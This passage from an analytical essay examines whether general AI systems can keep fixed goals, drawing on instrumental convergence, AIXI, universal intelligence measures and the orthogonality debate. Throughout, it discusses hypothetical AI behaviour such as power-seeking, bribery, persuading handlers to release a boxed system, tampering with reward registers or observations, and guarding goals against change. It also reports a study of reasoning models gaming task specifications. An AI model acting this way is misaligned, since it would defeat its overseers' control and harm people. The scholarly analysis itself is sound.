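The post also expresses doubt that anyone could define the most general search space, or that a program could handle one. But people can think of bribing the referee to win a chess game without having a complete list of possible actions, and some do.

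Engineers can easily give a system a goal about the actual world by accident. The digits of pi are fixed, but calculating as many as possible is a physical process that goes faster with more computers. Engineers can also give a system a goal about the wrong part of the world. Omohundro points out that a chess robot will have a memory register that counts its wins. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can increase the number directly without playing.

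AlphaGo lacked a general ability to learn, and so would a system that could learn about machines but not about people. The second system might find ways to get more computing power, but it could not come up with the idea of telephoning someone.

A system needs a channel for acting, because it could not carry out plans that never reached anybody. But limiting that channel is harder than it sounds. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that a superintelligence on an isolated computer, able to communicate only by text, might persuade its handlers to release it. Even a Go machine that could only place stones could still choose the moves most likely to unsettle its opponent.

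A system can reliably bring about a result without looking for new ways to do it. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one built from a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north when its body is in the hallway. It might tidy a house very well but never find a strange new way to do so, because nothing in it searches for one. Grace places systems on a rough spectrum, from a thermostat to a machine that keeps a room at 68 degrees by rebuilding the house, paying for research and running a mining empire. Buyers might prefer something well short of the far end, as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success by unforeseen means. A future system could plan Walmart's business competently and never consider manipulating its customers' brains, because its makers did not train that behaviour into it.

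*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) provides some evidence about how widely current systems search. It tested leading AI models in eight settings where a model could satisfy the literal wording of its task in a way that its makers did not intend. In four pairs of open-source models, reinforcement learning to improve reasoning raised the rate of this behaviour by between 32% and 170%. Every model also did it more often at higher reasoning effort, although the effect varied between settings. This suggests that Grace's reflex-driven systems are possible, but that the training now used to make models better at hard problems makes them less reflex-driven.

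### Goals with limits

The chess robot and the paperclip maximizer both have goals without an upper limit, since there is always another game to win or another clip to make. Grace notes that a system might instead have a goal that is easily satisfied, or care only about the near future. If the robot's goal were to win one game that starts at noon today, it would have a reason to stay on only until the game ended. It would not start a hedge fund to pay for tutors, because the money would arrive too late. The robot would be as general as before, and could still learn finance if that were useful to it.

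Limiting the quantity alone may not be enough. In a footnote to the 2012 paper, Bostrom considers a system whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it cannot be certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it checks. Suppose it is 99% sure of success after the first check, and each further check finds and corrects half of the remaining errors. Its chance of success rises to 99.5%, then 99.75%, then 99.875%. The gains shrink but never reach zero. If checking uses up nothing the system values, and it expects no other action to advance its goal more, it will keep checking and acquiring resources for more checks. A person would stop after the second count to do other things, but this system has no other goals.

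A deadline helps more. If the goal is to have 32 paperclips on a certain desk at noon, nothing the system does after noon can make success more likely. Asking for the paperclips "as soon as possible" does not have this effect, because late success still counts for something and another check might reveal a failure that the system can still correct. But a deadline does not rule out drastic measures before noon.

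Repeated goals may restrain a system in another way. A machine that had to make 32 paperclips every year could seize a power station to recount this year's batch, but people might then shut it down, and it would miss every later batch. That risk would soon outweigh the tiny chance of a miscount, at least while people could still shut the machine down.

### Whether such a system would be dangerous

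These examples support two separate claims. The first is that a general system can have a fixed goal. We can describe a chess robot that learns any number of subjects in order to win at chess, and nothing in the description requires it to have any other goal. The second is that such a machine would be dangerous, which needs further premises about what it would do and how much it could do without being stopped.

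*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that writers often run together. The weakest is that some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. The strongest is that they would pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Only the strongest claim supports the fear that AI will end human control of the future, and Thorstad argues that the leading arguments do not establish it. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

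Omohundro's robot would rob the bank because it values nothing except winning at chess. The number and content of a system's goals therefore affect how safe it is, but not how general it is. A machine that valued both chess and honesty could learn just as many subjects, but it would have a reason to leave Lee asleep.

Thorstad doubts that advanced systems would have goals as crude as the robot's. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that a general system can understand what people mean by a badly worded goal, but weaker evidence about how such a system would act, since a model may not do what it says it would. In the experiments on specification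 gaming, explicitly telling models not to exploit particular features of a task substantially reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. Exploiting a flawed task is still very far from taking power over humanity, so these results do not establish Thorstad's third statement either.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may predict less than people expect. He models an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events, and represents our ignorance of its goal by assigning random values to the final outcomes. For example, one option might let the agent choose later between outcomes A and B, while the other leads only to C. If we know nothing about the goal, each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so the option that keeps a choice open is better with a probability of two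 thirds.

But if the first option leads to a choice between A and B, and the second to a choice between C and D, we cannot predict which the agent will take unless we know what it wants. Tarsney proves that no general measure of power can rank every pair of options in this way. The prediction becomes firmer for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An option that lets the agent bring about any outcome is at least as good as every other option, whether the agent's goal is paperclips, chess or the digits of pi.

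## AIXI: one fixed rule, every computable environment

The chess robot and the paperclip maximizer are sketches in ordinary language, and a sceptic can reasonably ask whether anyone could state precisely what such a system would do. The blog post from Utrecht expressed doubt that anyone could even define the most general search space. In 2000, Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* described one candidate, an agent now known as AIXI, which applies a single unchanging rule to every environment that a computer program could simulate. AIXI is easiest to understand through a measure of intelligence that Hutter later developed with Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who had suggested the name AGI.

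### Adding up performance in every environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) surveyed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one, defining intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In the precise version, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In the paper's Two Coins Game, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. The observation is how the coins land, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. With fair coins, the best agent always guesses one head, which is right half the time. With biased coins, a good agent detects the bias and changes its guess.

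An agent's score combines its performance in all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ, meaning one for which a program could calculate the probability of each observation and reward. π is the agent's rule for choosing an action based on everything that has happened so far. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and Legg and Hutter include only environments in which the total cannot exceed 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, but usually no program much shorter than the list itself can print the results of a trillion coin tosses. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity. Υ (upsilon) is the score.

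Infinitely many environments cannot all carry the same weight, so Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones. They follow Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on this principle too. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and makes the next one 58.

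### A toy calculation

Suppose there were only three environments, A, B and C, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 2⁻² = 0.25, 2⁻³ = 0.125 and 2⁻⁵ ≈ 0.031.

| Agent | Reward in A (weight 0.25) | Reward in B (weight 0.125) | Reward in C (weight 0.031) | Score Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Specialist in C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Specialist in A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

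The generalist scores more than six times as much as the specialist in C, although it does only half as well in C. Breadth usually raises an agent's score this way, because each environment it can handle adds to the total. But the specialist in A beats the generalist, since A carries more weight than B and C together. The generalist would need a reward of about 0.62 in all three environments to match it. The generalist would also win if there were eight environments of 5 bits instead of one, because its score would rise to 0.31 while the specialist in A would stay at 0.25.

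Deep Blue resembles the specialist in C. Describing chess takes a fairly long program, so chess has little weight, and Deep Blue gets very little reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action, takes the action with the best record 90% of the time, and takes a random one otherwise. This learner would be hopeless at chess, but it can pick up simple regularities in a great many environments.

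Legg and Hutter then improve the learner. If it remembers the last two steps instead of one, it can exploit an environment that rewards alternating between two actions. If it also plans two steps ahead, it can do well on a playground slide, where resting at the bottom brings a small immediate reward, while climbing brings none until the agent slides down. Each version pursues reward just as the earlier ones did, but it can learn more environments and scores higher.

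### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to make any such ranking pointless. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives their general form, which is that no algorithm performs better than any other when performance is averaged uniformly over all possible problems of a particular type. People often cite the theorems to argue that no general-purpose algorithm exists and that engineers have to design each algorithm for a particular domain.

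A small case shows why the theorems hold. Suppose a program is given the first three digits of a four-digit binary string and predicts the fourth. Each of the eight possible openings occurs in two of the 16 strings, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so any fixed rule is right for exactly 8 of the 16. A rule that continues obvious patterns is therefore right no more often than a rule that always predicts the opposite digit.

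This result depends on counting all the strings equally. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that all but a tiny fraction of long strings have close to the maximum complexity, so a uniform average is almost entirely over noise, in which there is nothing to learn. The real world is full of patterns. If 0000 turns up four times as often as 0001, a program that sees three zeros and guesses another is right 80% of the time. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the uniform assumption absurd for real situations, and the 2023 paper argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, which suits neural networks. Some algorithms have an advantage once simple problems count for more than complex ones, which is why the theorems don't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure.

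The theorems still rule out absolute generality. A learner that does well where patterns continue has to do badly where they break, so a system can be general only across problems with some structure. This restriction is mild, because nearly everything anyone would want a system to do has such structure.

Favoring simple environments is only one way to weight environments unequally, however. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force against the exact scores, because nothing guarantees that the simplest environments matter most, and the specialist in A beats the generalist only because simpler environments get more weight.

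### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible Υ. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, builds it from two older theories. Decision theory determines the best action for an agent that knows how likely each outcome is. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, supplies the probabilities for an agent that doesn't. On each turn, AIXI goes through the same steps:

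1. It takes every computable environment as a possible explanation of its observations, with a starting probability proportional to 2^(−K).
2. It raises the probability of the environments that predicted its observations and rewards well, and lowers the probability of the rest.
3. For each action it could take now, it works out what each environment might return, what it would do next, and so on to the end of its planning period.
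4. It averages the total reward over all the environments, according to their probabilities.
5. It takes the action with the highest average, observes the result and starts again.

In a simple example, AIXI faces two buttons, and there are only three possible explanations of how they work. In A, which takes 2 bits to describe, the left button always pays a point. In B, which takes 3 bits, the right button always pays. In C, which takes 5 bits, a button pays only if it differs from the one pressed before, so the first press never pays. The starting probabilities are about 62%, 31% and 8%, so AIXI presses left. It gets nothing, which rules out A and leaves B at 80% and C at 20%. The right button will pay now under either of these, so AIXI presses it and gets a point. On the third press, the right button pays under B and the left under C. AIXI presses right again, because B is still four times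 as likely as C. If it gets nothing, only C is left, and AIXI alternates from then on.

The full AIXI does this with infinitely many environments, including chess, the coin game and, if a program could in principle simulate physics, the whole physical world and the people in it. AIXI therefore applies the same rule across the widest domain the formalism allows.

AIXI's domain is broad even though, like AlphaZero, it chooses from a fixed set of actions. AlphaZero's chess network chooses only among chess moves, while AIXI's actions are symbols with no built-in meaning, and it has to learn what they do. If these symbols were the keys of a computer keyboard, some sequences would move a piece on a chess website and others would place a telephone call.

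Hutter argues that unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because those problems are hard even to define properly. He offers AIXI as both a definition of the AI problem and a solution to it.

AIXI is the best agent only on average. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player answers yes, but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might answer no and live. AIXI would presumably die, but Legg and Hutter would still call yes the more intelligent answer, given what the player knew.

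### One goal or many?

Legg and Hutter's measure combines goals and domains in a single score. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, explain that an environment in this theory consists of dynamics, which determine how the world responds to actions, and a reward function, which scores what happens. Chess played to win and chess played to lose therefore count as two environments. An agent with a high Υ succeeds under many dynamics and many reward functions, so we can't tell from the score alone how much of it comes from each.

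Legg and Hutter chose this arrangement because they needed a way to tell the agent what to do. Building the goal into the agent would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would require the agent to understand language. A reward signal avoids both problems, and people use the same method when they train dogs with treats. Legg and Hutter say the agent's goal is fixed in a narrow sense, since it always seeks reward, but flexible in a broader sense, since one environment may reward winning a game and another solving a puzzle. By the definitions used for the chess robot, reward is AIXI's final goal and winning the game is an instrumental one.

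One could still object that the reward signal implicitly brings in many goals. A cleaner test would keep the scoring of outcomes fixed and vary only the environment's dynamics. Legg and Hutter thought a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system to interpret the state of the environment and reward the agent accordingly. They left it out because the simpler version was enough for their purposes.

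### A fixed utility function in place of reward

Other researchers have replaced the reward signal with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible history of actions and observations. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of universal agents, describes the "utility agent" proposed by Laurent Orseau in 2011. Its makers equip it with a utility function "at birth", and it maximizes utility from then on. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) sets out four agents in one framework:

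| Agent | Utility of a history |
|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the latest reward |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the moment the agent reaches a specified goal, otherwise 0 |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent correctly predicts its next observation, otherwise 0 |
| Knowledge-seeking | higher for histories that the agent considered less probable |

An engineer could replace any of these functions with another without changing how the agent learns. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, likewise separates the agent's goals, which it puts in the utility function, from the model the agent uses to predict the world.

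In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) generalize AIXI by replacing its sum of rewards with any continuous utility function, so the environments no longer need to produce rewards. They keep AIXI's mixture of all computable environments and prove that a best policy exists. The resulting agent has one fixed goal, chosen by its makers, and the same domain as AIXI, which makes it the most exact form of the claim that breadth does not require a variety of goals.

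Continuity is a real restriction, because it requires, roughly, that events far enough in the future hardly affect the total. Wyeth and Hutter give an example of what can happen without it. An agent can collect a payment once, and receives 1 − 1/t if it does so at step t. Waiting one more step always increases the payment slightly, so no plan is best, and an agent that waits forever gets nothing. A paperclip maximizer that counted clips over an endless future would break the condition if it valued late clips as much as early ones, but could satisfy it if it gave steadily less weight to later clips.

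The utility function must also cover histories that end, and some researchers interpret such an ending as the agent's death. In another of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, one action is safe and gives a reward of 1, while the other gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction. If each step counts half as much as the one before, the expected total is 1 for always playing safe and two thirds for always taking the risk. An agent that adds up its rewards will therefore play safe, even though its utility function doesn't separately reward survival. The same kind of agent would take the risk if its utility function rated early endings highly.

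Wyeth and Hutter's interest is partly practical. They suggest that AIXI would arguably seek power, even at its creators' expense, no matter what rewards they gave it. They also suggest that a utility function people could specify might help with alignment.

A fixed utility function may depend on what the agent observes rather than on the state of the world. Orseau and Mark Ring imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. They argued, without complete proofs, that reward-seeking, goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents would all use it. If an agent's utility depends on seeing paperclips, a convincing picture of paperclips is enough. Omohundro's chess robot could take a similar shortcut by changing the memory register that counted its wins. Such an agent could still be extremely general, but its makers would have given it a different goal from the one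 they intended.

### Why nobody can build AIXI

No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can run AIXI. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that even a program that may revise its answer any number of times before settling on the right one cannot compute AIXI. Such a program can compute a version of AIXI that performs within a chosen margin of the best, but in general an observer could never be sure that it had settled.

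Hutter also designed a limited version, AIXI-tl, which writers in the dispute over goal revision use as a counterexample. It considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per turn, and by Hutter's criterion it is more intelligent than any other agent within those limits. Its computation time is on the order of t × 2^l, so adding one bit to l doubles it. If l is 1,000, the length of about 125 typed characters, 2^l is roughly 10^301.

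The measure is equally hard to apply. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a random sample of environments. Legg and Veness developed an approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) because the original is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Other tests of breadth start from human abilities.

Like AIXI, an agent called AIQI combines a single objective with a very wide range of environments. Kim (2026) presents it in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. AIQI predicts the total reward that will follow an action without first modelling how the environment works. Kim proves that in the long run it performs within a small margin of the best possible, provided its initial beliefs give some weight to the truth.

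### The choice of reference machine

The scores also depend on the choice of reference machine, which the formula doesn't show. K is the length of a program on that machine, and a program that is short on one machine may be longer on another. For any two machines, the difference in length has a fixed limit, but a difference of 10 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about 1,000.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a bad choice of universal machine can make AIXI perform very poorly. They choose an arbitrary policy, possibly a very bad one, and construct a machine that gives great weight to the possibility that the agent will never receive reward again if it departs from that policy. An AIXI based on this machine follows the policy as long as it expects at least a little reward from doing so, and therefore never finds out whether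 departing from it would end the reward. Measured with the original machine, this AIXI can score close to the minimum. By a similar construction, an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum.

Leike and Hutter call these contrived machines unnatural. Legg and Hutter had expected that switching from one simple machine to another would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, so every ranking by Υ holds only relative to a choice of machine. Even Deep Blue's low score depends on that choice, since chess would have a weight of 0.5 on a machine with a one-bit instruction for it. The choice changes each environment's weight but leaves every computable environment in the sum, so AIXI's domain is equally wide on all of these machines.

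### An agent outside the world

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating the player. AIXI likewise acts on its environment from outside. It can learn that its rewards may stop, but it assumes that nothing in the environment can alter the rule it uses to choose actions. It also cannot fully model another AIXI, because AIXI is uncomputable and so is not part of any computable environment.

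Researchers have tried to model the agent as part of the world it acts in. A group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the environments access to a "reflective oracle", so that the agent and the environments it considers are equally hard to compute. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this version, but it still assumes unlimited computation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a framework that, according to Genewein and colleagues, lets an agent reason about environments containing other universal agents.

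AIXI's rule never changes partly because AIXI sits outside the world, which has no way to change the rule in the mathematics. A physical system's goals lack this protection, because engineers can edit its code and the system may be able to edit it too.

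## Would a general mind keep a single fixed goal? The dispute over an imagined Go player

Unlike AIXI, the chess robot and the paperclip maximizer could perhaps rewrite their own goals. Some philosophers doubt that a machine able to do this could be general and still keep a trivial goal. Müller and Cannon (2021) develop this doubt in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, using an imagined Go program of superhuman intelligence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) cites their paper as a rare scholarly work that argues systematically against the fear that AI could end humanity.

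### What the orthogonality thesis claims

The doubt is about Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Müller and Cannon picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where an agent can sit at any point. Chess computers illustrate part of this, since they range from weak to superhuman and all have the same goal.

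The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, but people often mistake it for a claim about which are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes this mistake to the name, since many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". On that reading, the thesis would imply that a superintelligence is extremely unlikely to have goals that suit people. The essay notes some of the same ambiguity in Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*, which defends a narrower version of the thesis. Armstrong argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, and he includes both theoretical agents, such as AIXI, and agents that somebody could physically build.

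A possible mind, even a likely one, might not last. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a critique posted in April 2026, concedes that very strange minds are possible. It objects that the paperclip maximizer example relies on a further, unstated assumption, that a stupid goal would survive open-ended reflection. The dispute over the Go player is mostly about this assumption.

### Leaving the board

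Müller and Cannon begin with the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

In the orthogonality thesis, "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. In the first premise, it means general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and humans can think about their goals as well as their means. The argument is invalid because its main term changes meaning partway through.

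One could repair the argument by using instrumental intelligence in both premises, but AlphaGo already has superhuman instrumental intelligence and threatens nobody, because it deals only with the board. Müller and Cannon use the word "frame" for the range of things that a system treats as relevant to its problem. To become dangerous in the way Omohundro's chess machine does, a program would have to step outside its frame and consider electricity, money and its opponent's state of mind. People often step outside a frame, as when an adult playing chess with a young child decides that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and lets the child win.

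They illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier finds good ways to carry out orders and stay alive, but the soldier's problem stays the same throughout the battle. A general has to keep redefining the problem as the situation changes, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that a system that can change frames as the general does should also be able to question its own goal.

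The general who gives up a battle and the adult who lets a child win at chess are both good examples of a mind with a wide view, but neither clearly shows anyone revising a final goal. The general has dropped an instrumental goal to win the war, which was the goal all along. The adult probably cared more about the child than about chess before the game started.

### AlphaGo+++

The Go player, which Müller and Cannon name AlphaGo+++, is a massively improved AlphaGo that chooses whatever will best help it win. They list 14 thoughts it might have. By their account, people who fear such a machine assume that four of these would be accessible to it and ten would not. These are some of them, in paraphrase:

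| Accessible | Not accessible |
|---|---|
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent to lose | It is more honourable to win by playing better |
| I can't win if somebody turns me off | I am responsible for what I do |
| The more I dominate the world, the better my chances | Dominating the world may violate people's rights |
| Killing everyone would improve my chances | Some things matter more than my winning at Go |

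A machine that can work out the thoughts on the left must understand a great deal about people. Müller and Cannon see no reason why it could not also work out those on the right, and they write that the line between the two "seems to be arbitrary".

They also point out that humans reflect on their goals, sometimes revise them, and act on the new ones. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that this was a poor way to spend a life. They argue that anyone who thinks a more intelligent machine could not do the same must explain why, and they consider two explanations. Perhaps no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to reflect on. Or perhaps the machine would see that its goal was bad but lack any motive to change it. They regard both as substantial assumptions that are neither stated nor defended in the standard argument.

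### Considering a thought and being moved by it

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that "accessible" is ambiguous. A thought is accessible to a system in the weak sense if the system can consider whether it is true, and in the strong sense only if the system can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider every thought in the table, because people can. It might still not accept them all, and greater intelligence would not always help. For example, a more intelligent system is better at rejecting falsehoods, so the thought that the moon is made of green cheese is less accessible to it in the strong sense.

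Whether the ethical thoughts are true depends on what their words mean. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", keeping a promise is no better than breaking it when the number of wins is the same. If "better" means "causes less suffering", the machine may readily agree that it would be better to spare humanity and then carry on anyway, because it cares about winning and not about suffering. On this account the line isn't arbitrary, because it separates the thoughts on the left, which are about how to win, from those on the right, which are about things the machine doesn't want.

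When Müller and Cannon invited LessWrong readers to criticise their paper, one reader made a similar point using a human instead of a machine. The reader imagined a woman who is certain that everyone she loves is in a secret prison, that the people around her are unconscious characters in a simulation, and that the prisoners will suffer forever unless White wins a particular game of Go. She would bribe the character playing Black, protect her own life and ignore appeals to honourable play. These beliefs would not make her less intelligent, and she could still pass an exam in ethics.

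### How a system would judge a new goal

Müller and Cannon had set out four ways in which a superintelligent agent might fail to change its goals. It might be unable to reflect on them, or able but never do so, or reflect without revising them, or revise them without acting on the new ones. Häggström rules out the first because a superintelligence can by definition do whatever thinking people do, and the last because a goal is simply what a system acts to achieve. He is unsure how often a machine would reflect on its final goal, and suspects that this depends on its design. (The reader on LessWrong added that a machine might fill galaxies with computers and prove theorems about Go for 30 million years before it stopped to wonder whether Go mattered.)

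His main answer is that the machine would reflect and then keep its goal. To decide whether one goal is better than another, it needs a standard, and until it changes, that standard is its current goal. Suppose a paperclip maximizer wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It expects a trillion paperclips if it keeps its goal and perhaps a thousand if it switches, so it judges switching to be much worse. By this reasoning, protecting a final goal is an instrumental goal, which writers on the subject call goal-content integrity. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) includes it among the instrumental goals that researchers have catalogued.

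The same reasoning implies that a machine would sometimes change its goal. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI, devoted to ecosystems, captures the paperclip maximizer and can read its final goal from its code, so pretending to agree is useless. If the maximizer adopts the captor's goal, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. Otherwise, the captor will destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it comes across. Agreeing produces far more paperclips, so the machine rewrites its goal. This result depends on how the machine makes decisions. Under functional decision theory, which is controversial, an agent may do better to be the kind that never gives in to blackmail.

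The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip-maximizing machine could not simply broaden its view and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had the goal of maximizing paperclips. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. This answer protects the thesis, but only by treating any change of goal as proof that the earlier goal was not final. It also means that nobody could tell which of the two goals a machine had, even after watching it make paperclips for a century.

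Humans may have no final goals in this strict sense. Häggström suggests that people change direction because they lack a clear view of what they want, and that their flexibility need not be a sign of intelligence. The closest human equivalent he gives for a paperclip maximizer is an addict who robs his poor old mother to buy heroin. The comparison is useful, but it can also support the opposing view, since many addicts do reflect on their craving and wish they didn't have it.

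### If there are moral facts

Häggström concedes that most of this reasoning would fail if three contested claims in moral philosophy were all true. The first, moral realism, is that there are objective moral truths. The second, a strong form of moral cognitivism, is that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them. The third, a strong form of moral internalism, is that any such agent that knows them must act on them. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it held, a superintelligent paperclip maximizer would learn that its goal was wrong and give it up. His answer to Lindenfors would then be circular, because it assumes that such a mind can have a stable final goal.

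He is sceptical of the combination but thinks it deserves some probability. Moral realism alone would not be enough, because a machine could know a moral truth without being motivated by it. Even all three claims together would not guarantee that people were safe. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best ethical outcome, though they do not endorse it.

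Following a suggestion from Armstrong, Häggström also describes the disagreement as one about which goals a mind could settle on if it kept revising its goal. It could settle on nearly any goal if the orthogonality thesis is right, but on only one if the tall order is right. There could also be a limited number of stable goals, or some minds might never settle. Both sides can accept this description, which replaces a dispute over the word "intelligence" with a question that someone might eventually investigate.

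### AIXI-tl as a counterexample

Another reader on LessWrong argued that AIXI-tl, the limited version of AIXI, seems to refute the claim that a general mind can't keep a narrow goal, because it is unambiguously superintelligent and its goal never drifts. Someone replied that AIXI cannot reason about its goals at all, so it is not an example of a system that reasons about its goals and keeps them. Müller and Cannon's paper also says that AIXI and similar systems have no room for revising their reward functions, as one of the two pointed out in the discussion.

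Each side is partly right. If someone could run AIXI-tl, it might predict very accurately what a moral philosopher would write about paperclips, because philosophers are part of the environment it models. But AIXI-tl is not part of that environment itself, so it could not treat a change in its own reward function as an event with consequences like any other. It therefore shows that a system can be competent across an enormous range of domains without being able to revise its goal. That leaves open whether a physical machine that could revise its goal would do so.

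A third reader suggested that Müller and Cannon may be making a claim about what general minds usually do, which a single exotic exception would not refute.

### Would so rigid a system be competent?

Loosemore (2014) makes another argument against the rigid machine in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. The title refers to an imagined AI that is told to maximize human happiness and decides to put everybody on a drip of dopamine, a chemical that the brain uses to signal reward. Its programmers protest that they didn't mean this, but the AI disregards them. Loosemore argues that an AI capable of this would also know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it has to cut its searches short, so it couldn't coherently treat its conclusions as beyond question. He predicts that it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take far more context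 into account.

This objection is strong when the machine's goal is to do what its programmers meant, because their protest is then excellent evidence that it has misunderstood. The objection is much weaker against a machine whose goal is simply to make paperclips. Such a machine could doubt and constantly revise every belief it had about alloys, markets and human behaviour without doubting its goal, just as a chess player who is unsure which move is best usually still wants to win.

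Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, partly closes this gap by arguing that a goal depends on the concepts that express it. A paperclip maximizer has to decide whether an object still counts as a paperclip after the machine has used up all the paper and all the people who might clip it. If it decides that the object doesn't, it will stop well short of turning the universe into paperclips. More exact wording would help only for a while, because technical terms depend on scientific theories, which can change. A chemist with eighteenth-century orders to collect phlogiston, the substance that burning materials supposedly gave off, would have to reinterpret them or give up. A learning machine's goal could shift in the same way, even if its wording didn't change.

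Totschnig then goes further, arguing that a general system would understand that goals need justification and so would adopt only goals that seemed valid to it. This argument faces the same difficulty as moral realism, because seeing that a desire has no deeper justification need not change it. People who learn that evolution gave them their taste for sugar rarely stop liking cake. Totschnig's first argument is more convincing, and it is enough to make a strictly fixed goal doubtful in any machine that keeps learning.

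He also explains why today's machines seem to confirm the orthodox view. A self-driving car can't learn anything outside road traffic, so it never encounters an idea that could change what its goal means or cast doubt on it. If he is right, a narrow domain helps keep a goal fixed, and fixed goals would be more common among narrow systems than among general ones. That might be another reason why people confuse narrowness with having a fixed goal.

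Recent papers are still divided in the same way. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the orthogonality thesis and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic, because what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That is good evidence about organisms, but engineers can choose a machine's goal without regard to the machine's survival. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) accepts the thesis. It treats intelligence as accepting a goal and optimizing within it, calls the capacity to question goals "wisdom", and notes that most definitions of AGI specify capability and leave the goal open. Much of what Müller and Cannon include in general intelligence would count as wisdom under this definition, so this part of the disagreement is about words.

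### If the Go player changed its mind

Suppose Müller and Cannon are right, and AlphaGo+++ concludes that some things matter more than Go. It abandons the game and works on restoring wetlands instead. It still understands hotels, telephones, banks and sleep, and it can still learn hydrology. Its domain is as wide as before, even though its goal has changed completely.

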